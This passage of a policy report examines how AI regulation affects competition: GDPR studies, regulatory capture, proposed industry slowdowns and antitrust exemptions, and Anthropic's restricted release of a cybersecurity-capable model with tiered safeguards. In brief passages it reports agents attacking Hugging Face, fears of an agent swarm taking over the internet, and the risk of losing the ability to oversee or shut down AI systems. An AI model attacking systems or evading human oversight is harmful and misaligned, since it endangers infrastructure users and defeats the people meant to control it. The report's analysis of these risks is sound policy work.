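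Another finding may apply more directly to the EU's AI Act. Websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more suppliers than websites with a large share, perhaps because the fines depend on worldwide revenue. The AI Act also bases its highest fines on worldwide revenue, so a developer with few European customers might decide that serving them is not worth the risk.

Investors also reacted to the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU, the United States and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. A relative fall can be larger than the actual one. If EU deals dropped from 100 to 90 while American deals rose from 100 to 120, the relative fall would be 25%,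 but the actual fall in EU deals would be only 10%.

New companies suffered more than established ones. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher, reports a relative fall of 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. First-round deals, which help a company get started, fell by 17.8%. Foreign investors cut their deals by 22.2%, and domestic investors by 12.1%. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries more and less exposed to data rules. In the more exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

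The original data end less than a year after the GDPR took effect, and the decline was largest in the first six months, so the 26.1% figure is not evidence of a permanent loss. Jia and colleagues also warn that their results are difficult to generalise. Applying them to AI calls for particular caution because a European start-up had to comply with the GDPR from its first customer, while an AI start-up takes on the main duties only once it passes a $500 million threshold. An investor who expects the company to be worth $50 billion by then will hardly care about $20 million a year. Investors could still hold back if they thought a legislature might lower the threshold or an agency might block the company's only model.

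In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%.

The apps that leave the market mostly have few users, because a developer knows what an existing app earns and withdraws it only if complying would cost more than the app is worth. But nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as total entry, so the apps that never launched would probably have included many popular ones. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

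Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. Their objection is stronger for exit than for entry, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a change in Google's policies could not easily explain. In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching one. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate the effect.

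The fall in app entry is the least relevant of the three GDPR findings to the new AI laws. Someone earning $300 a year from an app that collected Europeans' data had to comply with the GDPR or leave the market, but someone who trains a small model at home has no duties under SB 53. The finding would be much more relevant if a legislature applied the same duties to every developer.

### Studies of influence over AI policy

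The GDPR studies measure how a rule affected a market. Researchers who write about regulatory capture in AI have mostly studied how companies try to influence the rules, which is a separate question.

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies used agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions seem reasonable. Experts mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

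Only three of them discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of the three were doubtful. One said that developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies, since Anthropic alone now earns more than $5 billion a month. The other, an economist, said that the idea made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument holds up better, because anyone who wants to reach the frontier still has to spend far more on chips than on compliance. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

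Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing Metcalf, gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. If officials have to ask OpenAI how to test for a danger, the test they adopt may well suit OpenAI. But the same conditions would also help a company that wanted weak rules. Metcalf's argument is a good reason to watch how legislators write a safety law, but it doesn't show that any existing law has kept a competitor out.

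Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of capture by listing 27 mechanisms and looking for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms ranged from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what a technology can do. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The articles contained 249 instances.

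That total depends heavily on which articles they read and how they labelled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is a reasonable method, but another pair might have reached a different total.

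The list also counts tactics whether or not they work. A company's public complaint about unfair rules counts as a mechanism of capture even if every legislator ignores it, though Wei and colleagues would not call that capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the tactics affect regulation. The 249 instances therefore provide a lot of evidence about how companies seek influence, as reported by journalists, but they don't measure market shares, prices or the number of new developers.

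Besides the claim that regulation stifles innovation, the most common justifications in the articles were complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15 of them, and appeals to national interest and competitiveness. People normally use all of these to argue for fewer rules. If large AI companies were mainly trying to get strict rules passed, we would expect more arguments for them.

### Which rules the companies want

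Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. These figures show how much access companies have, but one has to look at particular bills to learn what the companies wanted.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the stronger Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic eventually gave it qualified support, and so did Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and Meta rejected the whole code.

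Wei and colleagues say that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. The following month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act.

Leading AI developers and their executives also fund opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation in American elections. Birhane and colleagues describe pledges of tens of millions of dollars for industry-friendly policies from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman backed Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It said it had raised $125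 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are early donations, not totals for the November elections.

The theory of bootleggers and Baptists, named after two groups that both wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays, could explain some of this. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed it in 1983. The bootleggers care a great deal about the details of the law. They want it to close the legal shops and do little else, because they would gain nothing if it stopped people drinking and would lose if it punished illegal sales.

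If large developers were bootleggers, they would favour rules that burden their smaller rivals more than themselves, such as a licence that every developer had to buy at the same price. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, because its main duties don't apply to smaller rivals. Most of the largest developers also fought the stricter bill that came before it. The theory therefore fits these laws badly as an account of big companies shutting out start-ups.

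It fits the rivalry among the big companies better. Anthropic was publishing a safety framework long before California required one, so SB 53 required little new work from it and may have required more from less careful competitors. The former congressional staffer described this motive. But those competitors include companies as large as Meta and Google, which can easily afford to write a framework, and making them write one does nothing to keep a newcomer out.

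R Street argues that AI safety advocates, the Baptists in its analogy, stoke public fears. It also cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25% rated its benefits as high. Advocates may have contributed to this concern, but with so many voters worried, politicians have a reason to pass safety laws even if no bootlegger lobbies for them.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists pattern also exists among opponents of safety rules. Many start-up founders and academics sincerely fear that regulation will shut them out, and a very large company that wants to avoid regulation can let them make the argument. One of the 27 mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues list is organising small businesses to oppose a policy.

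This evidence does not settle whether safety rules help the companies that oppose them. A company can oppose a rule because compliance will be expensive, yet still benefit because compliance is more expensive for its competitors. American technology companies lobbied hard against the GDPR, but Google and Facebook gained market share when it took effect. In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg called for other countries to adopt similar rules.

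### Costs under the new AI laws

Nobody seems to have published measurements of what companies have spent to comply with SB 53, or of whether fewer developers have entered the market since it took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect yet. The available figures are forecasts, mostly about other rules.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to their development costs. A company earning billions could easily absorb €400,000, but an extra 17% could put a start-up that was already short of money out of business. The paper adds that such costs encourage companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. Large companies are probably better at this too, since they can afford more lawyers.

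AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* describes how California state economists estimated the cost of the risk assessments that new privacy rules would require. After talking to people in the industry, the economists assumed 120 hours of work per company at $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800 in the first year. The total came to $89 million if the requirement applied to a quarter of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law, and would be about $354 million if it applied to all of them. These totals depend on the assumed hours, and the people best placed to estimate those hours would also have to do the work.

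Even with good data, researchers could not repeat the GDPR studies for AI laws. Johnson and colleagues had 27,000 websites to compare, but only a handful of companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, so a single bankruptcy or new entrant could change the result. Studying companies near the thresholds would be more useful. If several of them stopped training just below the computing threshold or reported revenue of $490 million two years in a row, that would suggest the laws were discouraging growth. Researchers could also replace the hypothetical $20 million with a real figure by asking each newly covered developer how many people it hired to comply and what it paid its evaluators.

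## Agreements to slow development and the antitrust exemption

A safety rule can help large companies as a side effect of its compliance costs. An agreement among those companies to slow development would affect competition directly, because its purpose is to stop them racing one another. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down together, and Anthropic's chief executive asked for an antitrust exemption, which would allow competitors to cooperate in ways competition law might otherwise forbid.

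### A petition, an essay and several refusals

In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate and verify a pause. By 30 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wanted the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, because "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

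Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not capable of more. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

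His plan has three steps:

1. Each company takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

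Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that evaluators confirm they have done so. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, also called for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) includes leaders at Google among the supporters.

The refusals began the next day, when David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Sacks wants to rely on product liability to keep the companies in check. Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News,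 *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, made the entrenchment argument. He said that companies that wanted new regulations were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that their request for an antitrust exemption as well should make everyone deeply suspicious. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two Republican senators were blunter that day. In remarks reproduced in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), Josh Hawley refused to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Ted Cruz asked why companies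 that thought they were about to destroy the world didn't stop.

Part of the dispute is over how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei's essay asked only for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let engineers share findings about a dangerous behaviour, but it wouldn't cover the limits on progress in Amodei's second step, because those require an agreement.

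### Why a company would not slow down alone

The petitioners answer Cruz's question with the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to keep racing. The table uses invented numbers to show one company's yearly profit minus its expected losses from AI accidents, including those its rival causes.

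| The company's choice | Rival keeps racing | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | $4 billion | $11 billion |
| Slow down | –$2 billion | $7 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the company makes more money by racing. The rival has the same choice, so both race and make $4 billion each, although each would make $7 billion if both slowed down.

A promise to slow down doesn't solve this, because each company would gain $4 billion by breaking it, but inspection might solve it. Suppose the companies agree to slow down for a year, and each will resume racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats for three months before its rival finds out earns a quarter of $11 billion plus three quarters of $4 billion, or $5.75 billion. It would have made $7 billion by keeping its word. With these numbers, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than about five months.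 This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment.

The example leaves out companies that never sign. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has testified that the American lead over foreign models has shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind, and American companies are a year away from building a dangerous model at their current speed. If the American companies slow to half speed, they will take two years, and Chinese labs working at full speed will build one first, in 18 months. The world would then gain six months to prepare instead of twelve.

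That calculation assumes Chinese labs would keep their pace without American help. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that part of their progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies jointly limited early access to their new models, Chinese labs would have less to copy. A slowdown in releases might therefore preserve the American lead longer than a slowdown in research would. Neither slowdown would last indefinitely without Amodei's third step, which he admits may be much harder to achieve.

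### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It could apply to a pause, such as an agreement among four AI companies to release no new frontier models for six months.

A claimant must first show an agreement. A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, and several chief executives who separately say the industry should slow down haven't necessarily agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that claimants need more than parallel behaviour to suggest a conspiracy. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Public calls for a slowdown carry some risk even if nobody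 responds, since the FTC has treated an unaccepted invitation to collude as an offence. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher that had used an investor call to suggest terms for ending a price war.

The four companies in the example have clearly agreed, and they compete with one another. Courts treat agreements between competitors more severely than those between, say, a manufacturer and a shop. The companies have also limited output, because customers will get fewer new products as a result of the agreement. For competitors, limiting output is close to fixing prices, and courts usually call both illegal "per se", meaning that they condemn the agreement without considering why the companies made it.

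Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The claimant shows that the agreement harms competition, the companies show that it also benefits competition, and the claimant can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could well hold a formal pause illegal automatically, without this analysis, citing what the Supreme Court said about limits on output in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college teams can't play football without agreeing on some rules. It still struck down the limits on televised games.

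Courts could reject safety as a defense for AI companies that agree to slow development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies that defended a slowdown agreement by saying that racing makes models dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

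Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the main difference is the size of the danger. The companies would have to persuade a judge that the danger was large enough to change the law.

Few companies would want to test this in court. Suppose the four companies have 20 million subscribers between them, and a court decides that the pause made each subscription worth $2 less per month. The loss over six months would be $240 million. Antitrust claimants receive three times their loss, so the companies would owe $720 million, and the claimants could collect all of it from any one company. State attorneys general can sue too. The companies might win, but their lawyers have good reason to advise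 them not to sign.

### Four kinds of pause

The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models. They resume once the developer has investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme and adds a fourth option, a law ordering companies to stop. The table shows the legal risk he sees in each and its likely effect on the race.

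| Kind of pause | What binds the company | Antitrust risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure only | Low | Small, since rivals may continue |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate | Large, if every leading company signs |
| Formal pact | A promise to the other companies | High | Large, if they can catch cheating |
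| Statutory duty | A law | Very low | Large, within the country's borders |

A pact needs clear commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove to a court that the companies had an agreement and show exactly what it restricted. Making the pact vaguer would make it harder to prosecute, but companies could then break it more easily.

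Using a shared auditor avoids direct promises between companies, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Courts have also found conspiracies in arrangements like this. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to discount warehouses. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had in effect agreed with each other, because each took part only on the understanding that its rivals would too. An AI company would presumably sign with the auditor on the same understanding. METR's work for Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't raise this problem as long as METR can't order either company to pause.

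A law requiring companies to slow development would almost remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also let a legislature set the pace. Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei moved towards it in his November essay, which proposed a speed limit as part of a federal law. Companies can already lobby together for such a law. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has largely protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbyists hope to hurt their competitors.

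### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced an exemption on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Senator Jim Banks's office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the text covers a good deal more. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information about six kinds of AI risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks:

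- theft, weaponisation or development of AI by a hostile state in a way that threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak security that could lead to one of these dangers or help a hostile state.

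Only the first of these always involves a foreign government, so the bill would permit a pause of the kind Amodei wants, provided the companies had the right reasons for it. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose.

Before a joint delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice explaining the risk and the planned restriction. They could begin as soon as they sent it, without needing approval. The bill doesn't limit how long a delay can last, and it keeps the notices secret from the public. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies couldn't prove their good faith and purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase AI risks overall.

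The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that would stay illegal. In the bill, that list limits only the permission to share information, while a joint delay has to pass the purpose test instead. A court would surely reject a price-fixing deal presented as a delay, but an agreement about which company may release its model first would be harder to classify.

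Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption in the House on 18 June, apparently for the annual defence bill. His version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is stricter in two ways. It protects companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, but doesn't expressly protect a binding agreement. It would also require notice to the attorney general and the FTC, either of which could go to court if the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The Senate bill has no such ground for a challenge, so a sincere delay that reduced AI risks would be lawful under it even if it ruined a competitor.

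Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. They no longer had it when the report appeared in mid-September. Companies still had no exemption in November, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether one was needed.

All six risks in the Senate bill are harms. A slowdown could also serve the power-based aim of giving legislatures and courts time to catch up, and Amodei says society needs more time for public deliberation. Companies that paused for that reason would lose the exemption, because their purpose would no longer be exclusively to reduce the listed risks. They would also lose it if they paused to keep one developer from getting so far ahead that nobody could check it. The drafters may have had no choice, since a court can't easily test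 whether a company slowed down for the sake of democracy. But the bill would let companies restrict competition, and their growing power would have no bearing on whether they qualified for the exemption.

### Who would set the order of the race

Critics who use the power-based framing worry that the leading companies would decide who may catch up. Amodei writes that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as a merit of the plan, because companies won't join if they expect to lose by it, but a start-up trying to take their customers would see it as a threat.

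How much a pause protects the leaders depends on its design. Suppose the best models of three companies score 80, 78 and 60 on some test of ability. If the companies agree not to improve on their own best models, the third stays 20 points behind the leader for as long as the agreement lasts, but if they agree only not to exceed 80, it can catch up. The ceiling is much fairer to newcomers, but it allows more companies to reach the level that prompted the pause. Anthropic warned in June, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a slowdown which let "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Safety and competition therefore conflict here, and the Senate bill would let the companies choose the design.

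The leading companies could also save a lot of money. If a company spends $3 billion on each new model and releases four a year, an agreement to release only two saves it $6 billion a year. Releasing fewer models would normally lose it customers to faster rivals, but under the agreement the rivals slow down too. Its executives might sincerely care about safety and also welcome the saving, and a court would struggle to tell which motive had kept the agreement going.

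Industries have misused this kind of cooperation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment it was meant to develop. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. (An American exemption would not protect AI companies in Europe.) In both cases competition would have made cars cleaner, whereas Amodei claims that competition makes AI more dangerous. The parallel is still uncomfortable, because outsiders had to rely on the companies to say how fast they could safely go.

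Competition among AI developers is also one of the few checks on them now, because a customer who dislikes one company's prices or conduct can go to another. Ferguson called this competition "pretty ferocious" in August, a month before he objected to an exemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If the companies meet regularly to set the pace of development, they may find it easier to agree on other things.

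In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks to use until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also wants Congress to regulate AI. She calls self-regulation by large technology companies a "proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). This objection is strong against a pact that the companies design and police themselves, but much weaker against a statutory speed limit, which the companies could influence only by lobbying.

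### Narrower exemptions, supervision and guidance

Supporters of the Senate bill reply that its scope is narrow enough to prevent abuse. Just Security's article, whose authors advised the sponsors' offices on the bill, says the bill's safeguards make misuse highly unlikely. It also gives modest examples of what companies can't safely do now. In one, the government reviews new models for 30 days before release, and several developers would prefer to give it 90. A developer that waited the full 90 days alone would release its model two months after its rivals. If they all waited, none would fall behind the others, but agreeing to wait might be illegal. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns have kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from even discussing how to counter distillation.

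These examples make a good case for exempting information sharing and short, fixed delays, but they don't show that companies need permission for delays of any length based on a secret notice. Congress could limit a delay to, say, 90 days unless a court or agency extended it, require the notices to be published with sensitive details removed, and add the House amendment's ban on unreasonable anticompetitive conduct. It could also require a ceiling instead of a freeze whenever a ceiling would be enough to address the danger.

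Closer government supervision is possible under existing law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials run the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It could arguably use it for AI too, but only if the president wanted to, and in September Trump plainly didn't. Using it would also give the president a lot of influence over which companies took part.

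Many antitrust experts would rather have guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC on what kinds of cooperation they consider legal. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on new ones. Felstead, writing in Lawfare in March, suggested that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. They did something similar in 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the following year.

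Guidance tells companies what federal agencies will do, but it doesn't stop subscribers or states from suing, as the September lawsuit shows. The usual safe harbours also have market-share limits too low for the companies that matter most. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, recommended restoring the old protection for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, and setting a limit of 25% for joint research. Two start-ups could qualify under either limit, but the combined share of the leading AI developers would be far above both.

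OpenAI has said that it needs no antitrust exemption. That is plausible for what companies have done so far, because each can invite evaluators or postpone its own model independently. It is also plausible for many shared technical standards, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to develop through a joint body, because courts generally allow competitors to set standards through a fair process. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep a rival's plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its code, claiming that the pipes were dangerous. The Supreme Court held that the companies could be liable, so an AI standards body that excluded a competitor's method for similar reasons would have the same problem. A formal pact to pause development would carry much more legal risk than independent action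 or standard-setting.

The experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts from across the political spectrum and published selected answers without saying how many experts held each view, so the results aren't a survey of the profession. One expert said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation in advance, saying that major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe. A third suggested leaving safety to a standards organisation working under current law.

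One expert preferred guidance to an exemption but objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The expert said that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, and that once agencies accept one reason unrelated to competition, they will have to consider many others. If that is right, guidance could reassure engineers who want to share test results, but it could not make a formal pause legal. Only Congress could do that, either by exempting the companies' agreement or by ordering the companies to slow down.

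## Withheld models and open-weight models

A developer can on its own withhold a dangerous model, without any agreement that might break competition law. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's skill at finding security flaws to its general programming skill, because a model that can understand and rewrite complicated software can also find the mistakes in it.

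Attackers and defenders both look for software flaws, which attackers write code to exploit and defenders patch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Mythos had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Willison agreed with Anthropic that defenders needed time to prepare.

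### Who received Mythos

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme to give defenders the model first. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and said it would donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

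Anthropic wrote in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. In June it offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

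Later that month Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against its use for hacking. By September it was selling one model in two versions, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1 refuses risky cybersecurity requests or passes them to another Claude model, while Mythos 5.1 answers more of them for vetted users.

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three levels of access and published who could apply for each. The table is based on Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

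| Level | Who may apply | What they may do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Respond to attacks, study malicious software, find and confirm flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also stage attacks on systems whose owners have agreed | A few weeks |
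| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; existing Glasswing members | Work with the fewest restrictions | By Anthropic together with the US government |

Anthropic tested the access levels on simulated attacks. The public model refused at the first prompt every time, and the model under Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, the model blocked none and completed 34, the same success rate as the model with no safeguards. Once an organisation has Red Team Access, safety depends on how well Anthropic has vetted it and whether anyone notices misuse.

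### What defenders did with the time

The harm-based case for withholding a model is that it gives people time to fix flaws before criminals can find them. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a hospital's record system in May, the vendor finishes a patch in June, and the hospital installs it in September. If criminals get an equally good model in December, the flaw will already be fixed. Had Anthropic released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals could also have found the flaw in May. The argument depends on people fixing flaws before similar models become available elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

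Mozilla, one of the partners, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. Anthropic later reported, based on a survey of some partners, that they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Todd notes that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

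Outsiders can check only the open-source part of the work, which Anthropic records in a public ledger. In the 2 November version, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings in all, most of which were not yet in the ledger.

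Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes on its own dashboard, with 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12% rather than 4%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the 629 include patches from maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. It also notes that neither count includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft quietly make in their own products. Most of the reports had also been in the ledger for less than two months.

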